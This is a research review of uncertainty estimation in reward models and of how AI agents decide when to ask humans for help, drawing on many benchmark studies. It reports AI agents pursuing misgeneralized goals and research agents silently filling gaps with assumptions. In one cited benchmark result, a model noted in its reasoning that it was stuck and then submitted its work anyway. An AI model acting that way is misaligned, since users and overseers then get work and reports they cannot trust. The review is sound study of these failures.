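Models that separated halfway through training lost about 63% of their disagreement, and the formula predicts a loss of 82% for models that separate with a tenth of training left. Disagreement fell by a further factor of two to four when members trained only LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights added to a frozen model. These figures come from models that predict text and may not hold for reward models, but the reward models in an ensemble usually share all of their pretraining.

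*Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) examines the same problem in an ensemble that predicts how a robot will move. Its five members share 89% of their parameters, so their disagreement can't reflect uncertainty that the shared part fails to capture. Using five complete models with independent starting weights improved the ratio of error to disagreement by a factor of 2, but their disagreement still wasn't a reliable margin of error.

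### More cautious averages

An agent could also protect itself by lowering the reward wherever members disagree. Hahami and colleagues show that the common ways of doing this are special cases of one formula:

effective reward = −β log(average over members of exp(−r/β))

A very large β gives the members' average, and a β close to zero gives the lowest reward that any member predicts. If the rewards are normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², the formula becomes μ − σ²/(2β), which is the average minus a penalty for disagreement.

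At distance 10 in the earlier example, the average reward is 5, the lowest is 4.5, and the penalised average with β = 1 is 4.875. The familiar alternative's reward is 0, so the agent chooses the new state under all three rules. Hahami and colleagues point out more generally that the effective reward is only as informative as the distribution of rewards behind it. Eisenstein and colleagues found generally small differences between such rules in their experiments.

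### A Bayesian linear head

A Bayesian linear head is the Bayesian last layer described earlier, applied to a reward model whose features z stay fixed. The standard deviation of a response's reward is

u = √(zᵀ H⁻¹ z), where H = λI + Σ (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ

The sum covers all the comparisons, z⁺ and z⁻ are the features of the preferred and rejected responses, and λ sets how strongly the method favours small weights before it sees any data. (The full formula gives close comparisons more weight, but *RewardUQ* uses this simpler version to save computation.)

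Suppose there are two features and λ is 1. In each of 399 comparisons, the two options differ by 1 in the first feature and not at all in the second. H then has 400 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. An option with features (1, 0) has an uncertainty of 0.05, while one with features (0, 1) has an uncertainty of 1, because no comparison has tested the second feature.

The state enters the formula only through z, so an urn and a vase with the same features get the same uncertainty.

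A second problem arises because H depends on differences between options. Suppose the second feature records green wallpaper, which is the same whether the robot folds or rolls the towels. If folding has features (1, 1) and rolling has (0, 1), each has an uncertainty of about 1, almost all of it due to the wallpaper. Replacing z in the formula with the difference, (1, 0), gives 0.05. A trigger should use the difference, or it will prompt questions about the wallpaper, which can't affect the choice.

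### Comparing the methods

*RewardUQ* compares this head with three kinds of ensemble:

- **Small heads.** Twenty small networks each predict a reward from the features of one frozen language model. An extra penalty keeps each network near its own random starting weights, so that they stay different.
- **LoRA adapters.** Eight sets of adapters change the language model's internal calculations as well as its final reward.
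- **Dropout.** A fine-tuned language model supplies the reward through the probabilities it gives to responses. Randomly switching off features just before its output, 20 times over, produces 20 different rewards.

The training data were three collections of comparisons, with about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 examples. The test was RewardBench, which covers chat, safety and reasoning. Some of the base models were general Qwen 3 language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Others were Qwen 3 versions with up to 8 billion parameters that had already been trained on about 26 million preference pairs.

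Each method gave every response a range of plausible rewards. A prediction counted as confident if the ranges of the two responses didn't overlap. The main score was

(confident and right) / (right + 0.2 × wrong) − (confident and wrong) / (wrong + 0.2 × right)

A model that is right on 80 of 100 pairs, 60 of them confidently, and wrong on the other 20, five of them confidently, scores 60/84 − 5/36 = 0.58. If it were confident about all 100, it would score only 0.40. Each response gets its own range, so a feature both responses share, like the wallpaper, can make a preference look uncertain when it isn't.

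No method was consistently best. The Bayesian head did best in most settings but fell behind the small heads on the smallest training set. The Bayesian head and the small heads can't change the features they receive, so they did much better with a base model already trained on preferences. With a general base model, the adapters and dropout did better.

Larger base models brought diminishing returns, which *RewardUQ* attributes to overconfidence. As models grew, confident correct predictions increased faster than confident errors decreased. Small models mostly gave probabilities near 0.5, but they were also slightly overconfident when their probabilities were further from it.

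The benchmark doesn't test whether uncertainty rises on inputs unlike the training data. A method could score well by separating easy comparisons from hard ones and still give the urn a narrow range. *RewardUQ* also deliberately leaves out reinforcement learning, in which a language model searches for the reward model's errors. All the base models belong to the Qwen 3 family, so the results may differ for other families.

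### Choosing comparisons well

Some researchers have had more success than Gleave and Irving in choosing comparisons. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) collected responses from 30 language models and used an ensemble of small heads to choose which two to compare for each prompt. A large language model, not a person, judged each pair. Models trained on the resulting data were as good or better with as little as one sixth of the usual annotations.

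The two best rules look for pairs of responses that may differ greatly in quality. One of them, DeltaUCB, picks the pair with the highest optimistic estimate of the probability that one response beats the other. Both did better than a rule that picks the pair with the most uncertain preference. The result therefore shows that pairs with a strong contrast in quality make useful training data, but it gives little evidence about whether disagreement reveals unfamiliar states.

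DeltaUCB might still catch some confident errors. At distance 10 in the earlier example, the new state looks almost certain to beat the familiar one, so the rule would send that pair to the judge. The method in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) gives priority to pairs with nearly equal rewards, so it would skip this one. But DeltaUCB is meant for building a dataset, and an agent that asked whenever one action looked much better than another would ask about most of its easy decisions.

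Other evidence is less favourable. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compares active with random selection for recent language models at equal budgets and finds random selection hard to beat. Its active method uses reward gaps and the language model's own uncertainty. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) adds that prompts with high disagreement may also be longer or lead to wordier responses. A fair test has to control for length, or a gain from choosing long prompts will look like a gain from choosing uncertain ones.

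### Training members to disagree

If ordinary training doesn't produce enough disagreement, a designer can add a term that encourages it. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tried this with language models. Disagreement rose at every size, but mostly because the members got worse, which largely cancelled the benefit. *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles* (2026) had better results with ensembles of image classifiers that share everything except the last layer. Encouraging varied predictions, rather than varied weights, recovered much of the diversity of a full ensemble.

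It may matter most where the members have to disagree. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, require agreement with the labelled training data but encourage disagreement on unlabelled data from the place where the system will work. Their method, DivDis, trains several output heads on one network to minimise

error on labelled data + λ₁ × mutual information between heads on unlabelled data + λ₂ × penalty for an implausible mix of labels

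Mutual information measures how well one head's outputs predict another's. Rewarding opposite outputs wouldn't work, because a head could reverse another's outputs while relying on the same feature. The final term stops a head from giving every unlabelled example the same label.

In the earlier toy example, everything in the blue box was broken. With unlabelled pictures of intact toys in the box and broken ones on the floor, one head could learn "in the box" and another "broken". DivDis then selects the pictures where the heads differ most for labelling, so a label for an intact toy in the box could settle which rule people meant.

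One test of DivDis used photographs of birds. In the training pictures, every waterbird had water behind it and every landbird had land. On the hardest combination of bird and background, an ordinary ensemble of two reached 34.8% accuracy, and using extra labels to choose its better member raised that only to 36.0%. DivDis with two heads reached 82.4%. In a separate comparison, DivDis with four labels from the new setting beat two fine-tuning methods that had 128.

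DivDis did worse than the best competing method on a standard collection of celebrity faces, where the misleading cue was only partly reliable. It reached 55% accuracy on the hardest group, compared with 81% for the other method, with the settings for both tuned on that group. All these tasks have a fixed set of labels, so the results don't show how well DivDis would work for rewards. The heads also share one network, so they can't disagree about whether an urn differs from a vase if the network gives both the same features.

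DivDis needs unlabelled examples of the new situation before it can train the heads to differ there. A household robot collects unlabelled images as it works, but it may capture its first image of an urn just as it is deciding whether to move the urn.

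## Agents that ask too late or not at all

An agent can fail to ask for help even when every object in front of it is familiar. Researchers tested an agent in the video game CoinRun with an ordinary coin in an unusual place. The agent could ask for help, but it mostly did so after it had run past the coin.

### The coin that moved

In the game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Touching the coin earns 10 points and ends the level, and nothing else earns points. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. They then put the coin in random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

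This is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but pursues a different goal from the one its training rewarded. The reward was correct throughout, but "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same points in training, so training gave the agent no reason to prefer the first. Getting stuck or running into a monster would instead be a capability failure. Langosco and colleagues consider goal misgeneralization potentially more dangerous, because a capable agent with the wrong goal can use its skills to reach very bad states.

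They also give a formal test. If τ is the path an agent takes in the new environment, its goal has misgeneralized when its reward is low and

p_agent(τ) > p_device(τ)

p_agent is the probability of the path averaged over agents that each pursue some reward function, and p_device is the same probability averaged over policies with no particular goal. In a small grid world, the test put the probability of being goal-directed at 99.99% for a policy that headed for the goal's old location and at 7% for a policy that got stuck.

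The wrong goal can be a feature such as colour, as well as a place. In one maze experiment, researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem 89% of the time. The training rewards were consistent with pursuing either colour or shape.

### Asking a mentor

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024), Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues tested whether asking for help would solve the problem. They trained one agent with the coin always at the right, and a second, the expert, with the coin in random places. The expert stood in for a human supervisor. Whenever the first agent asked for help, the expert chose its action for that step. The researchers ran each method of deciding when to ask on 1,000 levels and compared the methods at equal rates of asking, so they didn't have to set a penalty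 for asking.

At each step the agent calculates a probability for every possible action and draws one at random according to those probabilities. The first five query triggers measured its uncertainty about what to do. They fired when:

- the highest action probability was low
- the highest logit was low
- the probability of the action it had drawn was low
- the logit of that action was low
- the entropy of all the action probabilities was high

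Trinh and colleagues set the thresholds from the training levels. The agent would have crossed a 20th-percentile threshold, for example, at 20% of its steps in training.

All five triggers did better than never asking, even when the agent asked very rarely, and they did not differ significantly from each other. But the agent asked most often at the right-hand wall and rarely at the coin. The triggers measure uncertainty about the next action, and an agent that has learned to go right has no reason to be uncertain as it passes a coin. At the wall it can't go any further, and it had never been stuck there in training because touching the coin had always ended the level.

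With a threshold at the 20th percentile, the agent asked at about 20% of its steps in the new levels too, and the other percentiles matched just as closely. Moving the coin had therefore hardly changed how often the agent was uncertain.

The team then tried Deep-SVDD, a detector that trains a network φ to map familiar inputs into as small a sphere as possible and scores each new input by its distance from the centre c:

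score(x) = ‖φ(x) − c‖²

One version of the detector received the game's raw images, and the other received features from the agent's second-to-last layer. The feature version clearly beat the five action triggers, while the image version barely did. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the coin takes up too few pixels to stand out from changes in the background, ground and monsters. With the feature version, the agent asked for help throughout the level, but they found no correlation between when it asked and when a coin appeared in the middle of the level.

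A trigger that asked with a fixed probability at every step, regardless of the state, significantly outperformed the action triggers and did about as well as both versions of Deep-SVDD. Its advantage over the action triggers probably came from timing. If the coin is within easy reach for five steps, a trigger that asks at random 10% of the time has a 1 − 0.9⁵ = 41% chance of asking at least once during those steps, while a trigger that asks only at the wall has no chance.

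### What the features left out

To see how much better the timing could be, Trinh and colleagues trained two helpers on levels with moved coins. At each step, a helper decided whether the agent or the expert should act. One helper received the raw image, and the other received only the agent's features. No real agent could train this way, because it would need access to the new situations in advance. Both helpers did far better than every trigger and also outperformed the expert playing alone.

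| Helper's input | Asked when the coin was present | Asked when the coin was absent |
|---|---|---|
| Raw image | 11.4% of the time | 0% |
| Agent's features | 6.1% | 13.4% |

The first helper learned to ask when the coin appeared in the middle of the level, so the coin is a useful cue and a helper can learn it through this kind of training. The second helper had the same training and incentive but didn't use the coin. It tended to ask near ledges, where the coin often lay in its training levels. Trinh and colleagues infer that the agent's features don't represent the coin, since training had never required the agent to distinguish the coin from the end of the level.

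The evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. The helper may have relied on ledges because that worked well enough, even if its input contained some trace of the coin. A more direct test would be to train a classifier to tell from the features whether a coin is in view. The ledges also don't explain why the second helper asked less often when the coin was present. If coins often lie on ledges, a rule based on ledges should have made it ask more often.

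Langosco and colleagues' results are mixed on whether similar agents represent the coin in their features. Each agent has a critic that estimates how much reward is still to come. Across 950 images, the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of the level, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. This is consistent with the coin being missing from the features. But when the team mapped which pixels affected the estimate, the maps highlighted the coin as well as the end wall. The agents also missed the moved coin less often than a policy that could not see it would. Their features may therefore contain a weak signal of the coin, which a detector could easily miss among stronger ones.

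### From missing features to silence

The CoinRun results suggest a general argument:

1. The agent asks only if a score crosses a threshold.
2. The score depends on the state only through the agent's features.
3. The features omit differences that didn't affect the reward in training.
4. Some of those differences affect the reward later.

The agent doesn't ask about a new state that differs from a familiar one only in what the features omit, even when the answer would change what it should do. An agent that uses an ensemble has the same problem if the ensemble's members share those features.

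The gap may also persist. If people answer only when the agent asks, and it never asks about a coin in the middle of the level, later training will have no signal for adding the missing feature. If the agent instead asks in such a state with probability q, it will get its first answer after 1/q encounters on average, which is 50 if q is 0.02. Nobody has tested whether the gap persists in CoinRun, because Trinh and colleagues' agent used each answer for a single step and didn't learn from it.

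Each premise is open to objection. The first fails if the agent also asks on a schedule or at random, or if people step in without being asked. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of its coding agent, Claude Code, interrupted it in 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%. But people can interrupt in time only if they are watching and can see that something is about to go wrong.

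The second premise fails if the detector has its own access to the raw input. The image version of Deep-SVDD had this access but gained little from it, so the detector also has to give weight to the right part of the missing information.

The third premise is only a tendency, because networks often keep some information that their training didn't need, as the traces of the coin suggest. An agent built on a broadly pretrained model also starts with many features that its own reward never required.

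The fourth premise is true of some of the differences that an agent's features omit, but not most. For example, an agent whose features omit the wallpaper is usually right not to ask about it.

The argument is consistent with the finding that asking always beat not asking, because it predicts only that the coin itself won't prompt a question. An agent can still ask for other reasons and get useful help by luck. In CoinRun, even a question at the wall can help, presumably because the expert can turn back for the coin if there is time left. But if a robot asks only after emptying an urn of ashes into the bin, it is too late for the expert to help.

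### Whether broad pretraining changes the result

Language models are the best test of the third premise, because they learn from far more varied data than a CoinRun agent. They seem to represent missing information. *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs* (2025) traces the ambiguity of a question to small groups of neurons. In *FinInteract* (2026), a simple classifier reading two models' activations identified which type of ambiguity a financial question contained with 80% accuracy, compared with 60% for always guessing the most common type. According to the paper, this result needs further controls, including one for the wording of the questions. Yet frontier models in the same benchmark tended to answer the most obvious reading of a question instead of asking.

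*Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) compared how often language models recognise ambiguous questions with how often they ask for clarification. It tested ten models, all now old, on 1,000 factual questions, 575 of them ambiguous, such as "Who was the president?" with no year. Most models correctly labelled 60% to 80% of the ambiguous questions when asked to judge whether they were ambiguous, but when simply asked to answer, none sought clarification on more than about 5% of them. Giving the models relevant Wikipedia passages made clarifying questions even rarer. The gap between recognising ambiguity and asking about it is smaller than these figures suggest, because many of the models also labelled a large share of the clear questions as ambiguous.

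Newer models ask for clarification more often, though the trend isn't steady. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), a helper tells a model which puzzle piece to place, sometimes ambiguously. GPT-4.1 asked in 2% to 4% of turns, GPT-5 in 17% to 24%, and GPT-5.5 in 6% to 9%. When given images, all three models were less likely to place a piece when their estimates of which piece the helper meant were more spread out, so their uncertainty did affect their behaviour.

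Agents on long tasks have to notice gaps as they work. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed three to five essential details from each of 300 programming and database tasks, or made them unclear. An agent could recover each detail by asking a simulated person about it. The table shows the share of tasks solved within three attempts, both when the agent had all the details and when it had to ask for the missing or unclear ones. The last two columns show how many of the gaps the agent asked about and how many of its questions were relevant.

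| Model and task | Solved with all details | Solved with the option to ask | Gaps it asked about | Relevant questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, database | 91% | 39% | 61% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, database | 89% | 35% | 59% | 36% |
| GPT-5.4, database | 86% | 17% | 23% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, programming | 69% | 9% | 35% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, programming | 85% | 5% | 36% | 48% |
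| GPT-5.4, programming | 67% | 1% | 27% | 52% |

GPT-5.4 mostly acted on wrong beliefs without detecting that anything was missing, much as the CoinRun agent ran past the coin. Claude Opus 4.6, by contrast, often detected a problem. In 45% of what the team classed as alignment failures, it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and then submitted its work anyway. A better detector would not have helped in those cases, because the model had already detected the problem.

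Some agents make an assumption instead of asking. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) removed details from questions for three agents that search the web and write research reports. Most often, the agents showed no sign of noticing that details were missing. When they did notice, they usually stated an assumption and carried on. Their reports met fewer of the user's original needs, but the citations were as accurate as before, so checking them would not reveal the problem. The agents' searches also used fewer words from the user's question and more that came from neither the question nor anything they had read. Wen and colleagues suggest that the agents filled the gaps with what they had learned in training.

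More recent models also often ask about the wrong things. In *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026), simulated users described 74 web tasks in their own words, often leaving out requirements. Nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, asked 609 questions in 3,330 runs, and only 24% of the questions were about a requirement the user had left out. In 60% of the runs that scored lower than with the original instructions, the agent acted on what the user had said and still got something wrong. In 17%, it lost points only on requirements the user never mentioned, so failing to ask was not the main reason for the lower scores.

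Anthropic found that, in everyday use, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. However, Anthropic cautions that Claude Code may not stop at the right moments and may ask unnecessary questions.

Broad pretraining therefore weakens the third premise but doesn't ensure that the agent asks. These tests also mostly concern gaps in instructions, which are common in text and often discussed. A state that no one has considered, like the first encounter with lava in Lavaland, may not resemble an ambiguous request.

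### Random and scheduled questions

Since the agent's features can't suppress a random question, random asking avoids the problem in the second and third premises. It also did well in a much larger study by some of the same researchers as the CoinRun experiment. Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, introduced YRC-Bench, which covers 19 environments: three grid worlds, 11 video games and five robot-arm tasks. An agent that has mastered its training tasks meets different ones and can hand control to an expert at any step. For each step the expert takes, the agent's score is

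reward − α × (the expert's average reward per step)

If the expert averages 0.2 points per step and α is 0.5, each step of help subtracts 0.1 points from the score. When α is 1, an agent that always hands over control scores about zero. The researchers averaged performance over a range of α values because the burden of helping varies between settings.

A designer has to choose the threshold, or the rate of random asking, before seeing the new tasks. Danesh and colleagues chose it by simulating the setup on the training tasks, with a deliberately undertrained copy in the agent's role and the fully trained agent in the expert's. Methods tuned this way performed best in 14 of the 19 environments.

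YRC-Bench compared 23 methods, and none came first in more than three environments. Random asking beat more sophisticated methods in several environments. Triggers based on the agent's logits significantly outperformed Deep-SVDD in 10 environments, the reverse of their order in the earlier CoinRun experiment. The order may have reversed because the agents faced a different kind of change. YRC-Bench includes CoinRun, but its new levels are harder and don't move the coin to a misleading place. An agent that lacks the skill for a level may well be unsure what to do, whereas one with the wrong goal can be quite sure. The benchmark shows that random asking is a strong baseline in general, but it doesn't retest goal misgeneralization.

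Random asking works best when help is useful over many steps. If a robot decides only once whether to sweep a hearing aid into the bin, asking 10% of the time will save the hearing aid only one time in ten. It will also produce about 100 questions for every 1,000 decisions, nearly all of them pointless.

The greater value of occasional random questions may be in the data they collect. Langosco and colleagues found that agents were much more likely to learn the right goal when just 2% of their training levels had randomly placed coins. Random questions could provide similar examples, if the agent learns from the answers. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) looks for a remedy in training instead. It describes the danger as a shift from training levels that almost never distinguish the true goal from a proxy to new levels that nearly always do. If a designer could find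 more levels that distinguish the two, the agent would need to ask fewer questions later, but someone has to include those levels among the possible ones first.

Scheduled questions have had mixed results with language models. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) instructed an agent that writes database queries to ask 2, 4, 6 or 10 questions before submitting its work. This recovered a substantial part of the lost performance, with diminishing returns. When told to ask ten questions, the agent asked on average 4.8 about ambiguities that annotators had marked, 2.9 about unimportant details and 1.8 that the user couldn't answer.

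In *PersonaCUABench*, by contrast, GPT-6 Astra's average score on the simulated users' requests was slightly lower when it had to ask at least one question before acting (0.421, compared with 0.434 without the requirement). On one set of tasks with complete instructions, the score fell from 0.583 to 0.472 because the simulated users answered with constraints that weren't part of the task. An agent that asks early may also not have found out yet what it needs to know. In *HiL-Bench*, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps in database tasks when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the task description. A schedule for asking questions should therefore spread them over the task.

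### A separate view of the world

Another repair is to give the trigger its own encoder, a network that computes features from the raw input, so that it doesn't depend on the agent's features. In YRC-Bench, Danesh and colleagues trained helpers on the new tasks, as in the CoinRun diagnostic, and varied their input. Helpers that received the raw observations did better in 15 of the 19 environments than those that received only the agent's internal features or action probabilities. The researchers conclude that an agent trained only to act alone doesn't learn anything useful about its own uncertainty, at least not in a form that's easy to extract.

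A separate encoder keeps information available, but it can't determine which differences matter. The helper that received raw CoinRun images learned this from rewards on levels with moved coins. Deep-SVDD received the same kind of images without those rewards, and its questions were no better timed than random ones. A large pretrained image model would probably represent the coin more clearly, but detectors that use such models still miss most new kinds of objects within a familiar setting. A separate encoder probably needs some training on when to ask.

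### Learning when to ask

Some robots calculate when to ask from a list of possible goals. In *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025), a robot estimates the probability p(g) of each goal g that a person might have, and computes the entropy

H = −Σ p(g) log p(g)

The robot asks only if it expects the information to be worth the interruption. With four equally likely goals, the entropy is 2 bits. If one goal has a probability of 97% and the others 1% each, the entropy is 0.24 bits, and the robot will probably carry on without asking. As with inverse reward design, though, the right goal has to be among the possibilities the robot considers. A robot whose list contained only "go right" would have an entropy of zero, so it would not ask. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) similarly has a robot ask which of several options a person meant,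 so that robot also needs the relevant options on its list.

Other methods learn from examples when to ask for help. *INSIGHT* (2025) trains a help trigger for robots whose control model outputs actions as a sequence of tokens, using the model's uncertainty about each token. Detailed labels gave the most reliable results, and coarser labels were a practical alternative. Because the trigger relies on uncertainty about actions, it could still miss cases where the robot pursues the wrong goal with low uncertainty.

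Language models can also learn to ask better questions. *HiL-Bench* trained a 32-billion-parameter model with a reward of +0.3 for each question about a real gap in its information and −0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question. At the end of each task, the model also earned a reward equal to the share of gaps it had found. After training, it asked about more of the gaps, asked fewer irrelevant questions and solved more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on programming tasks, and vice versa, which suggests that it learned something general about when information is missing.

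Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that prompting alone made models ask about everything or ask vague questions. Their method, CIGAsk, rewards a question by how much the user's reply raises the probability that a fixed reference model gives to the correct answer. A second reward depends on whether the original request was ambiguous. *CLEAT* (2026), another learned method, asked about 85.6% of vague instructions in one test. It chose correctly between asking and answering for 84% of all instructions, vague and clear, so it wasn't asking every time.

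All three methods train on cases where someone already knows that a detail is missing, or what the right answer is, so they should help most with the kinds of gaps their designers thought to include. The transfer between programming and databases is encouraging, but both involve written tasks with details that people deliberately removed. That transfer doesn't show that a robot would learn to ask about an urn that looks like a vase. These methods also depend on someone being there to answer.

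Even a well-timed question may not get a useful answer. *Beyond expert users* (2026) tested shopping agents with simulated customers who hadn't fully worked out what they wanted. GPT-5.2 chose correctly 57% of the time when clarifying questions could bring out every preference, but 28% when some preferences emerged only through other actions. Someone who has never considered what a robot should do with a relative's ashes may need to think before answering.
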